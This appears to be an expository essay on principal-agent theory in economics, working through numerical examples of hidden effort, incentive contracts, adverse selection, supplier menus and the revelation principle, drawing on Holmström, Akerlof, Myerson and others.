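# Principal-Agent Problems and What Changes When the Agent Shapes the Principal's Beliefs

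## Principals, agents and what each of them knows

A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts on behalf of another (the principal), knows something the principal does not, and wants something different. Patients depend on physicians in this way, shareholders on managers, and landlords on tenant farmers. Economists who study contracts ask what terms the principal should offer when it cannot fully check the agent's work, and how much it loses as a result.

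Suppose a firm must decide whether to build a new plant and relies on an outside adviser's recommendation. The plant will gain the firm 100 if it succeeds and lose it 100 if it fails. Whether it will succeed is the state, the fact about the world that determines the right decision. Before any advice, the firm thinks success and failure are equally likely, so building without advice is worth nothing on average. With an adviser who is right nine times in ten, the firm builds about half the time and gains 80 on average when it does (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100), so the advice is worth 40. Advice that is right half the time is worth nothing, because it is no more accurate than a coin toss. The firm cannot directly observe which kind of adviser it has hired or how the adviser reasons.

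*The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook by Laffont and Martimort (2001), traces the difficulty to the combination of conflicting objectives and private information, either of which is harmless alone. If the adviser wanted exactly what the firm wants, the only question would be how to pass on its private knowledge. If the adviser had its own aims but no private knowledge, the firm could write a contract that dictated every step. But firms hire advisers for their greater knowledge. The book quotes Kenneth Arrow's 1968 remark that the principal selects the agent for specialised knowledge and so can never hope to check the agent's performance completely.

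### Where the theory came from

Adam Smith described the problem in 1776, when he predicted that company directors would watch over other people's money less anxiously than partners watch over their own. The formal theory came much later. According to Laffont and Martimort, Arrow brought the idea of moral hazard from insurance into the study of management in 1963, and Robert Wilson (1968) and Stephen Ross (1973) then treated it as an agency problem. Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* defined agency generally as a relationship in which an agent acts for, on behalf of, or as representative of a principal in some domain of decisions. Barry Mitnick presented an institutional version at a political science meeting the same year, and he says in *Papers on the Theory of Agency*, a page about his early work, that he and Ross arrived at the theory independently.

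Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, applied the idea to the owners and managers of corporations. They defined an agency relationship as one in which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and hands over some authority to decide. They defined agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing its good conduct (bonding), and the residual loss from decisions that still go wrong for the principal. For the firm and its adviser, a second opinion is monitoring, a deposit that the adviser forfeits if it hides a conflict of interest is bonding, and the residual loss comes from building bad plants and turning down good ones. Earlier writers had mostly worked on how to design the best contract. Jensen and Meckling assumed that people solve that problem tolerably well and set out to explain the arrangements that result.

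They also warned against treating a firm as a person with motives, since a firm is a bundle of contracts among people who disagree. The example here treats the firm as one person anyway, as most of the theory does.

### Who moves when

In this literature, a contract is a rule that the principal fixes in advance to set the agent's pay for each result the principal may observe. A workable contract must satisfy the participation constraint, which requires that the agent do at least as well by accepting the contract as by taking its outside option, meaning whatever it could get by refusing. It must also satisfy the incentive constraint, which requires that the agent prefer the intended action or report to every alternative.

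Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, divided principal-agent problems into hidden action and hidden information. The older names, moral hazard and adverse selection, came from insurance, and he thought they fitted only special cases. Hidden information is usually called hidden type when it is a fact about the agent that the agent knows before the parties agree terms. The agent takes a hidden action after they agree.

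| Step | Hidden action | Hidden type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm offers a contract | The adviser knows its own ability or costs; the firm does not |
| 2 | The adviser accepts, or takes its outside option | The firm offers a contract, or a menu of them |
| 3 | The adviser chooses, unseen, how carefully to study the project | The adviser picks from the menu, or takes its outside option |
| 4 | Care and luck together produce a result | The adviser does the work |
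| 5 | The firm pays what the contract sets for that result | The firm pays what the chosen contract sets |

Under hidden action, the principal and agent have the same information when they sign the contract, but the principal cannot observe what the agent does afterwards. The usual remedy is pay that depends on results. Under hidden type, the agent knows its type before signing and the principal does not, and the usual remedy is a menu of contracts designed so that different types of agent choose different ones.

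An adviser can present both problems at once, along with a further complication. After signing, the adviser studies the project and learns something about the state. The firm then sees the recommendation but not whether the adviser's findings support it. Arrow classed such cases as hidden information, where the principal may observe the action and still not know whether it was appropriate.

Economists measure the loss from hidden information against the first best, which is the best arrangement available with full information. Suppose that careful study costs the adviser 10 and raises its accuracy from 50% to 90%, and that the adviser's outside option is worth nothing. If the firm could watch the adviser study, it would pay 10 for work worth 40, and the two sides together would be 30 better off. The second best is the best arrangement available given what the firm cannot observe. In some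 special cases it yields the same 30, but usually it yields less.

Commitment is the principal's ability to bind itself in advance to a response that it may later want to change. Suppose the firm ties the fee to whether the advice proves right, and the adviser dislikes risk. Once the adviser has finished its study, but before anyone knows whether the advice is right, the risky fee can no longer affect how carefully the adviser studies, and both sides would gain by replacing it with a fixed sum. But an adviser who expected that change would have had no reason to study carefully, so the firm does better if it can rule the change out when it signs the contract. Laffont and Martimort assume that a court enforces whatever the parties agreed, but they concede that this assumption is less innocuous than it looks, because judges need incentives too.

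A firm can commit by contract to an adviser's pay, and even to how long it will keep the adviser, but not to what it will believe. For example, it cannot bind itself to keep thinking the adviser is competent after five bad calls in a row.

### What one call does to a reputation

The firm's prior is the probability it gives a claim before seeing some evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives the claim afterwards. The firm uses Bayes' rule to update from one to the other, weighting each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true.

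Let the claim be that the adviser has high ability, where ability means the accuracy of its private information about the state. A high-ability adviser is right 90% of the time and a low-ability adviser 50% of the time, and the firm thinks the two equally likely. The adviser's reputation, which is just the firm's probability of high ability, therefore starts at 0.50. Assume also that the adviser reports what it finds, and that the firm eventually learns whether the plant was a good idea even if it never builds it. (Real firms often do not learn this, and the omission matters a great deal for advice.)

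If 100 such advisers, 50 of each kind, each make one call, 45 of the able ones are right and 5 are wrong, while 25 of the others are right and 25 are wrong. Able advisers make 45 of the 70 correct calls, so a correct call raises an adviser's reputation to 45/70, or 0.643. They make 5 of the 30 wrong calls, so a wrong call lowers it to 5/30, or 0.167.

The fall is more than twice the size of the rise. A wrong call is stronger evidence than a correct one because able advisers seldom make mistakes, while weak advisers are right half the time. A correct call multiplies the odds of high ability by 1.8 (0.9/0.5) and a wrong call multiplies them by 0.2 (0.1/0.5), so it takes three correct calls to make up for one mistake.

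Rises are also more common than falls, and the two balance exactly: 0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 × 0.167 = 0.50. A firm that updates correctly therefore cannot expect its opinion to rise or fall on average. But if advisers know their own ability, the able one expects an average reputation of 0.595 after one call, and the weak one expects 0.405. The weak adviser therefore has more reason to want the firm to judge it on other evidence.

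### The classical assumption about evidence

That arithmetic depends on the firm knowing how often each kind of adviser is right. The classical theory assumes the principal has equivalent knowledge. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), states this assumption explicitly for hidden action. The probability distribution F(x|e) gives the chance of each result x at each level of the agent's effort e. The principal and agent hold the same beliefs about F and know each other's preferences, so the principal can forecast what the agent will do under any contract, even though it never sees the agent do it.

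Suppose 90% and 50% now describe careful and careless work by one adviser, instead of two kinds of adviser. Holmström shows that the best contract rewards results that are more likely under careful work and penalises results that are less likely under it, with larger adjustments when the evidence is stronger. The firm sets pay as if it were inferring from the result whether the adviser had been careful. But it already knows the adviser was careful, because it chose the contract to bring that about. After a wrong call, the firm cuts the fee even though it correctly believes that the adviser did the work and was unlucky. Holmström calls this "quite surprising", since there is nothing left to infer. In the basic hidden-action model, then, the result changes the agent's pay but not the principal's belief about the agent's conduct.

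The rest of the subject depends on the classical assumption that the agent can affect the result but cannot control the rule linking conduct to evidence, which the principal knows. This assumption allows for dishonest agents. Holmström's later models give the agent a second activity, which he calls manipulation, that raises the measured result but is worth nothing to the principal. The principal in those models knows how manipulation affects the measure, expects it, and weakens the incentive accordingly. Although the principal overpays for the measure, its beliefs are correct.

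Ross and Arrow, two founders of the theory, knew that it left something out. Ross assumed that the agent's act affects the fee only through the payoff and that both parties hold the same beliefs about the state. He then noted that people sometimes hire an agent precisely because the agent has better information about the state, and that anyone who sets this aside must show they are not "throwing out the baby with the bath water". Arrow pointed out that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. He allowed that these evaluations may not be the objective, reproducible observations that the theory uses, but added that perhaps nobody could construct a theory about any other kind of observation.

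The assumption is harder to defend when the agent gives advice, because the firm scores an adviser by comparing the recommendation with the outcome, and the adviser chooses the recommendation. Suppose that four projects in five succeed, and that everyone knows it. A low-ability adviser who reports its worthless findings is right 50% of the time. If it ignores them and always recommends going ahead, it is right 80% of the time. A firm that still assumes 50% will raise the adviser's reputation to 0.643 after a correct call, when the proper figure is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 0.529. The weak adviser knows no more about plants than before, but it has changed how often weak advisers are right, which is one of the two figures the firm needs to interpret the record. A firm that recognises the habit can correct for it, but only by working out what each kind of adviser would choose to say.

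### Three beliefs

An agent may shape what the principal believes about three different things:

- **The state.** Will the plant succeed? The firm acts on this belief when it decides whether to build.
- **The agent.** Is this adviser any good? The firm acts on this belief when it decides whether to hire the adviser again, and at what fee.
- **The work.** Did the adviser study this project properly? The firm acts on this belief when it judges performance and awards any discretionary part of the pay.

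An adviser's ability doesn't determine how thorough they are on a given job, so the second and third beliefs are distinct, though easy to confuse. In Holmström's basic model, the third belief stays fixed, as the docked fee showed, because the principal has already worked out what the agent will do. It starts to change once the principal is unsure how the agent responds to the principal's terms, a possibility that Ross mentioned but mostly set aside.

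Most of an agent's work changes only one or two of these beliefs at a time. A landlord may learn something about a tenant farmer's skill or diligence from the harvest, but the farmer does not get to tell the landlord what the weather was. Advice can change all three beliefs at once, before there is any result. Suppose again that four projects in five succeed, and that the firm believes the adviser is reporting its findings. A recommendation to go ahead raises the firm's probability of success from 0.80 to 0.90. It also raises the adviser's reputation from 0.50 to 0.60, because an able adviser would recommend going ahead 74% of the time and a weak one only 50%. A firm with no other evidence is also likely to take an answer it expected as a sign of careful work. A recommendation to stop lowers the probability of success to 0.63 and the adviser's reputation to 0.34, and the adviser knows this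 before it decides what to recommend.

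## Hidden action: paying for results when effort cannot be seen

The hidden-action model leaves out advice and begins with work whose result both sides can check. Suppose the firm goes ahead with its plant and hires a manager to run the construction. If the manager works hard, the plant opens on schedule with probability 0.8. If the manager makes little effort, the probability is 0.4. The firm can see when the plant opens but not how hard the manager worked, and it cannot be sure of the manager's effort from the date, because the plant may open on time or late in either case. Assume that the manager will never need another job, so the contract is the only reason to work hard and reputation plays no part.

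### A manager who dislikes risk

Let the manager value a wage of w at √w. Each extra unit of money then adds less value than the one before, which makes the manager risk-averse. For example, a certain 25 is worth 5 to the manager, while an even chance of 0 or 50 is worth about 3.5. Working hard subtracts 1 on this scale, and the manager's outside option is worth 4. The firm is indifferent to risk.

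If the firm could see effort, it would pay a flat 25 on condition that the manager worked hard. The manager would get 5 units of utility from the wage and lose 1 from the effort, leaving the 4 that he could get elsewhere. When effort is hidden, a flat wage gives him no reason to work hard, because he collects the same 25 either way. The firm therefore has to pay him more if the plant is on time than if it is late.

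The algebra is easiest if the contract sets utilities and converts them into wages at the end, as Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) do in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*. Let S be the utility of the wage for a punctual plant and F the utility of the wage for a late one. The contract must satisfy two constraints:

- Participation: 0.8S + 0.2F − 1 ≥ 4
- Incentive: 0.8S + 0.2F − 1 ≥ 0.4S + 0.6F

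The incentive constraint simplifies to S − F ≥ 2.5. Hard work raises the chance of the better wage by 0.4, so that wage must be worth 2.5 more to the manager than the worse one to offset an effort cost of 1. The cheapest contract meets both constraints exactly. If the manager were getting more than 4, the firm could lower S and F without changing the gap between them. If the gap were wider than 2.5, the firm could save money by narrowing it, because the manager would bear less risk. Solving the two equations gives S = 5.5 and F = 3, which we square to get wages of 30.25 and 9.

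The expected wage is 0.8 × 30.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 26, compared with 25 in the first best. The manager is no better off, because expected utility is still 4. The extra 1 only compensates the manager for a risk that the firm could have carried at no cost.

The firm must also decide whether hard work is worth its cost. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, split the principal's problem into two steps. The principal first finds the cheapest contract that induces each action, then compares those costs with what each action brings in. Here a manager who is free to coast will accept a flat 16, so hard work costs the firm 10 more and raises the chance of a punctual plant by 0.4. The firm therefore pays for hard work only if punctuality is worth more than 25. If effort were visible, the extra cost would be 9 and the threshold 22.5. If punctuality is worth 24, the firm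 lets the manager coast, even though hard work would leave the two of them better off if the firm could see it.

If effort comes in degrees, the same loss can take the form of reduced effort. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, describes a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run. In his numerical example, effort falls from 1 under full information to ½ when the owner can observe only the running time.

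### A manager who cannot pay a fine

Risk aversion is only one reason hidden effort is expensive. Suppose the manager cares only about the average wage, hard work costs him the equivalent of 10 in money, and his outside option is worth nothing. A punctual plant is worth 100 to the firm, and a late one is worth nothing. The probabilities are as before.

A manager like this could buy the project. In *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, Stole (1993) describes this as selling the enterprise to the agent. The manager pays the firm 70 in advance and keeps the 100 if the plant opens on time. Working hard then adds 40 to the manager's expected receipts at a cost of 10, so the manager works. The firm collects the whole gain of 70 (0.8 × 100 − 10), and neither side loses anything because effort is hidden.

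But one time in five this manager works hard and still loses 70. If the manager has no savings, or the law forbids negative wages, the firm cannot use this arrangement. Economists call such a floor on the agent's pay limited liability. With a floor of zero, the firm does best by paying nothing if the plant is late and a bonus b if it is on time. To motivate effort, the bonus must satisfy 0.4b ≥ 10, so the firm sets it at the minimum, 25. The manager expects to be paid 0.8 × 25 = 20, spends 10 on effort, and keeps 10.

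The firm cannot take that 10 back, because a manager who coasts under this contract still collects 25 four times in ten, an average of 10 for no effort. The manager will work only if working is at least as good as coasting, so the firm has to leave the manager 10 above the outside option, a surplus economists call a rent. Its size depends on how often an idle manager finishes on time by luck. If that happened only one time in ten, a bonus of about 14.3 would be enough, and the rent would fall to about 1.4.

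The firm now keeps 60 of the 70. The other 10 is a rent that the agent gains, whereas the extra wage for the risk-averse manager only offset the burden of risk. The two sides together therefore lose nothing as long as the firm still pays for hard work. But the rent may deter the firm from doing so. Hard work is worth its cost whenever punctuality is worth more than 25, but the firm has to pay 20 for it and so wants it only when punctuality is worth more than 50.

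There are usually more than two possible results, so the firm must also decide which ones to reward. Poblete and Spulber (2011), in *The Form of Incentive Contracts*, study a risk-neutral agent with limited liability and find that the best contract rewards extra output only when the return to encouraging effort exceeds the cost.

### Why pay follows the evidence and not the value

The value of punctuality decides whether the firm wants hard work. Once it does, the wages depend on how strongly each result points to hard work, so they are 30.25 and 9 whether the plant is worth thirty or thirty million.

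A likelihood ratio measures this. For each result, take its probability under hard work, subtract its probability under coasting, and divide by its probability under hard work. A punctual plant scores (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5 and a late one scores (0.2 − 0.6)/0.2 = −2. For a principal who is indifferent to risk, Holmström's formula for the best contract, in the two-effort form that Stole gives, is

1/u′(w) = λ + μ × (likelihood ratio)

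Here u′(w) is the utility the agent gets from one more unit of wage, and λ and μ are constants that make the participation and incentive constraints hold. For the risk-averse manager, 1/u′(w) is 2√w, λ is 10 and μ is 2, so the rule reduces to √w = 5 + (likelihood ratio). This again gives a utility of 5.5 for punctuality and 3 for lateness. The full-information wage gave a utility of 5, so lateness lowers the manager's utility by 2 and punctuality raises it by only 0.5, because lateness is evidence four times as strong.

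More output can therefore earn less pay. Stole gives an example with three levels of output, whose probabilities are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 under high effort and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 under low effort. The likelihood ratios are −0.25, −3 and 0.8. Low output is about equally likely under both effort levels, so it is weak evidence of low effort, while middling output is four times as likely under low effort. For an agent with the risk-averse manager's preferences, the best wages are about 23.0 for low output, 6.7 for middling output and 31.8 for high output.

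If a middling result paid less than a poor one, an agent who expected a middling result would be tempted to throw some of the output away. Stole points out that a principal whose agent can do this may also have to ensure that pay never falls as output rises. Much of the literature avoids the problem by assuming the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that higher output is always stronger evidence of effort.

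Mirrlees showed in 1974 that if output follows a normal distribution and the principal can impose unlimited punishments, the principal can come as close as it likes to the first best. It pays a flat wage unless output is extremely low, in which case it punishes the agent severely. Sufficiently low output is almost conclusive evidence of slacking, and an agent who works is almost never punished. Limited liability rules this scheme out because it caps what the agent can lose.

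### Which signals belong in the contract

If pay should follow the evidence about effort, the firm should look for evidence beyond the result itself. Holmström proved that an additional signal can make both sides strictly better off if, and only if, it provides information about the agent's action that the result does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. A signal adds no information if, once the result is known, the probability of each reading of the signal is the same whatever the agent did. The joint probability f(x, y; a) of result x and signal y under action a then splits into g(x, y) × h(x, a).

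Suppose an inspector visits the building site once and files a good or a bad report. A hard-working manager gets a good report 60% of the time and an idle one 40% of the time, independently of whether the plant is late. It is a poor test, but the risk-averse manager's contract should still use it:

| Result and report | Probability if the manager works | Probability if the manager coasts | Best wage |
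|---|---|---|---|
| On time, good | 0.48 | 0.16 | 30.25 |
| On time, bad | 0.32 | 0.24 | 26.91 |
| Late, good | 0.12 | 0.24 | 18.06 |
| Late, bad | 0.08 | 0.36 | 5.64 |

The expected wage falls from 26 to 25.75. Holmström's proof shows why even such a noisy report is worth using when the manager dislikes risk. A small payment that depends on the report adds negligible risk but strengthens incentives in proportion to its size, so some dependence always helps.

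A signal about luck can also be useful, because it changes how much the result reveals about effort. Holmström's repairman should get more when the machine failed because of a part outside his control, and farm workers should not be blamed for a crop that a natural disaster destroyed. The same reasoning explains a common form of accident insurance. If care affects the chance of an accident but not the amount of damage, the size of the loss reveals nothing about care, so an insurer that is indifferent to risk should charge a fixed deductible and cover everything above it.

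The principle does not measure how much a signal is worth, and inspectors cost money. Holmström suggests collecting the extra evidence only after bad results, or at random. With the figures above, a firm that sends the inspector only to late plants lowers the expected wage to about 25.77. This achieves more than nine-tenths of the wage saving from inspecting every plant, with a fifth of the visits.

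Taken literally, the principle implies very complicated contracts. In 1979 Holmström thought real contracts supported this, since they have separate clauses for strikes, accidents and natural disasters. But in *The Theory of Contracts*, Hart and Holmström (1986) concede that optimal contracts in these models often become "monstrous state-contingent prescriptions", and that the theory often predicts much more complex terms than people write.

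### More than two ways to behave

So far, the manager could only work or coast. When effort can take any value, the incentive constraint must ensure that the agent does not prefer any other level to the intended one. Early writers used the first-order approach, which replaces this constraint with the simpler condition that the agent should not gain from working slightly more or slightly less. Mirrlees showed that this can give wrong answers, because an agent who would lose by working slightly less may still gain by stopping work altogether. Grossman and Hart devised their two-step method to avoid relying on the first-order approach.

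Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, show when the first-order approach can fail. In their main example, a risk-averse manager with $50,000 of savings runs a small company and cannot receive a negative wage. If the manager's outside option is very poor, the best contract pays nothing for output below about $113,000 but requires effort that would produce about $177,000 on average. Under those terms, the manager is indifferent between making the full effort and making almost none, which the first-order approach would miss. Once the outside option is worth more than about $600, the approach works, because the firm has to offer more and does so by increasing the reward for success. Azevedo and Wolff prove that the approach is valid in general when the outside option is good enough, provided that higher output is always evidence of greater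 effort. The approach is therefore most likely to fail where a powerful employer can drive down the manager's terms.

Extra choices also weaken the informativeness principle. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb illustrate this with an agent who can invest in a project within the firm's expertise, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that suits the agent's own research interests. Hours in the office are evidence about shirking, but if the main temptation is the far-fetched project, rewarding attendance doesn't help, because an agent pursuing that project will also be at the office all day. An audit of where the money went would help. They also find cases in which a signal that bears on every alternative is still worthless, because the agent is equally tempted by several of them and a payment that discourages one encourages another. These cases depend on exact coincidences,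 though, so a signal that helps to detect every alternative is nearly always useful.

### Work that nobody measures

A larger problem was that the models did not explain why so many people work for a fixed wage. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, call it a puzzle that firms use such weak incentives even where good, objective measures of output are available. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

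Holmström and Milgrom's leading example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and the ability to speak and write well. In the model, the agent divides effort among tasks and earns a fixed sum plus a bonus rate times measured performance. With a single task, the best bonus rate falls as the measure gets noisier and as the agent gets more averse to risk. With two tasks that compete for the agent's energy, the best bonus rate also falls when one task is unmeasured, even if the other is measured perfectly.

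Suppose a teacher puts effort a into tested skills and effort b into untested ones, each worth 1 per unit to the school. The teacher's personal cost is ½a² + ½b² + ½ab − a − b. The last two terms mean the teacher enjoys some of each kind of teaching even without a bonus, and ½ab means more of one makes the other more tiring. The school can measure a perfectly with the test but has no way to measure b.

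| Bonus per unit of a | Effort on tested skills | Effort on untested skills | Value to the school minus the teacher's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The best bonus rate here is 0.5. If only tested skills mattered, it would be 1, the full value of the work. But here a bonus of 1 does no better than no bonus, because the losses from neglected teaching and extra strain cancel the gain in test results.

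Sometimes the best bonus rate is zero. Holmström and Milgrom consider a home remodelling job in which the owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the job is worth nothing without those unmeasured qualities, that the contractor will put in some attention without a bonus, and that the contractor finds attention to either task equally burdensome. With any bonus for punctuality, the contractor then puts all their attention into finishing on time. A fixed fee is best even if the contractor is indifferent to risk, because without a bonus the contractor has no reason to refuse the owner's preferred division of attention.

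The employer can also change the job instead of the pay. Holmström and Milgrom find that if the tasks can be separated, the employer should put the easily measured ones in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weak incentives. The employer can also restrict what employees do on the side, and the restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure. For example, a salesperson on commission needs less watching during business hours than an official on a salary.

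The field evidence that Holmström and Milgrom cite fits this account, although it concerns the terms people agree to rather than how hard they work under them. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied electronic components firms, many of which used their own sales staff in some districts and independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard the firm thought it was to measure each person's sales. Fast-food companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid the company at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit.

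Holmström and Milgrom attribute the gap to ownership. A franchisee gains if the restaurant becomes more valuable over time, so the franchisee also needs an equally strong reason to sell food today. A salaried manager has no stake in that long-run value, and a large sales bonus would give the manager a reason to neglect it. The comparison is useful because the restaurants are so alike, but the companies chose which ones to franchise and who would run them, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The figures also cannot show whether the franchisees' stronger incentives raised their output, or by how much.

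### A measure that only work can move

A teacher who drills pupils for the test neglects other things, but the pupils still learn what the test measures. Holmström and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Her pupils' scores no longer measured even the basic skills.

The plant manager's contract relied on the classical assumption that only hard work could raise the chance of a punctual record from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose instead that a manager who coasts has time to get some late plants certified as open, which raises the chance of a punctual record without hard work to 0.6. A firm that knows this must double the gap in utility between the two wages from 2.5 to 5, by paying 36 for a punctual record and 1 for a late one, and its expected wage is then 29. If the chance reaches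 0.8, a punctual record is equally likely whether or not the manager works, so no contract based on the record can induce effort. A firm that does not know about the certificates will keep offering 30.25 and 9, and the manager will coast, because coasting now gives a utility of 4.5 and working still gives 4.

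## Hidden type: designing terms when the agent knows more about itself

The plant manager and the firm knew the same things when they signed their contract, but often one side already knows more. The owner of a used car knows how it runs, someone applying for health insurance knows how ill they feel, and a supplier knows its own costs.

Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* that this kind of knowledge can stop people trading altogether. Suppose the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot judge quality, so all cars sell at the same price. If that price is 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth 0.75 on average to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help,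 because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw. At any price p up to 2, the average car on offer is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys.

If the owners knew as little as the buyers, ignorance would do no harm. Owners would value any car at 1 and buyers would value it at 1.5, so all the cars could sell, at a gain of 0.5 each.

Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. When an insurer raises its premium, the healthier applicants drop out, and those who stay cost more on average to insure. Private insurers might therefore be unable to afford to sell insurance to this age group, even if everyone in it were willing to pay the expected cost of their own cover. Akerlof thought this was a strong argument for Medicare, the public scheme for older people.

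### Evidence from insurance

A simple test for adverse selection is whether people with more insurance have higher expenses than similar people with less. Akerlof cites a 1956 survey of 2,809 families that allows a rough version of this test. Among men aged 55 to 64, the insured had average medical expenses of $105 and the uninsured $66, as the theory predicts. Among men over 65, the insured averaged $70 and the uninsured $80, the opposite of the prediction.

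Akerlof suggested that insurers were especially wary of older applicants, and the survey also found that 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital cover, compared with 31% of those over 65. If insurers turned away the sickest applicants, the insured would look healthy even though the sick were keener to buy. The gap among the younger men is not conclusive either, because people may see a doctor more often when someone else pays (moral hazard). The survey is suggestive at best, since it did not compare people whom an insurer would have treated alike.

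Several later studies found no link between cover and risk in life, car or health insurance, while others found one in health insurance, long-term care insurance and annuities. Insurers' own checks may explain why some studies found no link. Cautious people may also buy more insurance and take fewer risks, which would hide adverse selection or even reverse the pattern.

### A menu for two kinds of supplier

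In Akerlof's market, every car has to sell at the same price, but a principal who writes the contract can offer the agent a choice of terms. Suppose the plant is now open and the firm buys q units of a component from a single supplier. They are worth 10q − q²/2 to the firm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Each unit costs the supplier either 2 or 4 to make. The supplier knows which, and the firm thinks the two are equally likely. The supplier's outside option is worth nothing.

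If the firm knew the supplier's cost, it would buy until the value of one more unit, 10 − q, equaled the cost of making it, either 2 or 4. It would pay a low-cost supplier 16 for 8 units, or a high-cost supplier 24 for 6 units. Its gain would be 32 or 18, an average of 25.

These terms fail when only the supplier knows the cost. A low-cost supplier that claims to have high costs gets 24 for 6 units that cost it 12 to make. It makes a profit of 12, but would have made nothing if it had reported its costs honestly. The firm ends up with 18 whichever type of supplier it has.

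Let the contract meant for the low-cost supplier ask for x units and pay X, and let the one meant for the high-cost supplier ask for y units and pay Y. The menu must satisfy four constraints:

- Participation, low cost: X − 2x ≥ 0
- Participation, high cost: Y − 4y ≥ 0
- Incentive, low cost: X − 2x ≥ Y − 2y
- Incentive, high cost: Y − 4y ≥ X − 4x

A constraint binds when it holds exactly. At the best menu, the participation constraint binds for the high-cost supplier and the incentive constraint binds for the low-cost one. Wendner's *Information Economics* derives this pattern for a general two-type model. If the high-cost supplier were making a profit, the firm could cut both payments by the same amount without changing which contract either kind prefers. If the low-cost supplier strictly preferred its own contract, the firm could cut X alone. The low-cost supplier always participates, because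 it could make a profit even on the other contract. The high-cost supplier won't choose the larger order, because it would lose money on it.

So Y = 4y and X = 2x + 2y. The low-cost supplier earns 2y above its outside option, which is its cost advantage of 2 on each unit in the *other* contract. Economists call this an information rent. The firm cannot reduce it by changing x, so it leaves x at 8. It can reduce it by ordering less from the high-cost supplier:

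| Order from a high-cost supplier | Rent of a low-cost supplier | Firm's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 19 |
| 5 | 10 | 19.75 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 | 6 | 19.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 |

Cutting the sixth unit loses little because it is worth only slightly more than it costs to make, while each unit cut saves the same amount of rent. The best menu offers 24 for 8 units or 16 for 4. A low-cost supplier earns 8 and a high-cost supplier earns nothing, so the supplier's expected profit is 4. The firm's expected profit is 20, which brings the total to 24. Of the 5 that the firm loses from the original 25, 4 goes to the supplier and 1 is lost to both.

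The more likely the firm thinks low costs are, the further it cuts the smaller order, because it expects to pay the rent more often. If the probability of low costs reaches three-quarters, the firm does best to order nothing from a high-cost supplier. *Adverse Selection* (Dean, 2017) summarises the standard result for more than two types, in which each type is indifferent between its own contract and that of the next less efficient type. Only the most efficient type produces the efficient amount, and only the least efficient earns no rent.

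### Why honest reports are enough to study

Instead of asking about costs, the firm could post a payment for each quantity and let the supplier choose how much to deliver, which is how Holmström (2016), in *Lecture Slides*, sets up the problem. It could also haggle or make a series of offers. No procedure beats the menu, because of a result called the revelation principle. Any outcome that people can reach in equilibrium under some procedure can also be reached by asking them for their private information, under terms that make it best for them to answer honestly.

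Myerson (2007) gives a short proof of the revelation principle in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. The proof starts with any procedure in which each person has chosen the answer that is best for them, which may be a lie. A trusted mediator then asks everyone for the truth, works out the answer each would have given in the original procedure, and does what that procedure would have done with those answers. Nobody gains by lying to the mediator, because a lie would only replace the answer they had already chosen as best with a different one. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), and several economists then extended it independently.

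In Myerson's example of a sale, the object is worth 0 or 80 to the seller and 20 or 100 to the buyer. Each value is equally likely, and each side knows only its own. A mediator asks for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, proposes the price halfway between them. A seller with a value of 0 who expects an honest buyer makes 30 on average by telling the truth and 45 by claiming 80. In one equilibrium, the seller always claims 80, the buyer is honest, and they trade at 90 whenever the buyer's value is 100. The mediator could get the same result by ignoring the seller's answer and proposing 90, and the seller would then have no reason to lie.

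The revelation principle lets an economist search only the honest plans and still find the best result that any plan can achieve. Myerson finds that the best honest plan here misses a worthwhile trade one time in twelve. No other way of bargaining can miss fewer, because some honest plan would match it.

Getting an honest report is easiest when the agent has nothing to gain from the answer. In another of Myerson's examples, investors must put up 100 for a project that returns 240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A good manager succeeds half the time and a bad one a quarter of the time, so only the good manager's project is worth funding. The investors can ask managers which type they are, provided they pay only for the manager's time. A bad manager then gains nothing by claiming to be good. A bonus for success, like the one that made the plant manager work hard, would give a bad manager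 a reason to claim to be good, because a bad manager would collect it a quarter of the time.

### What the firm must promise not to do

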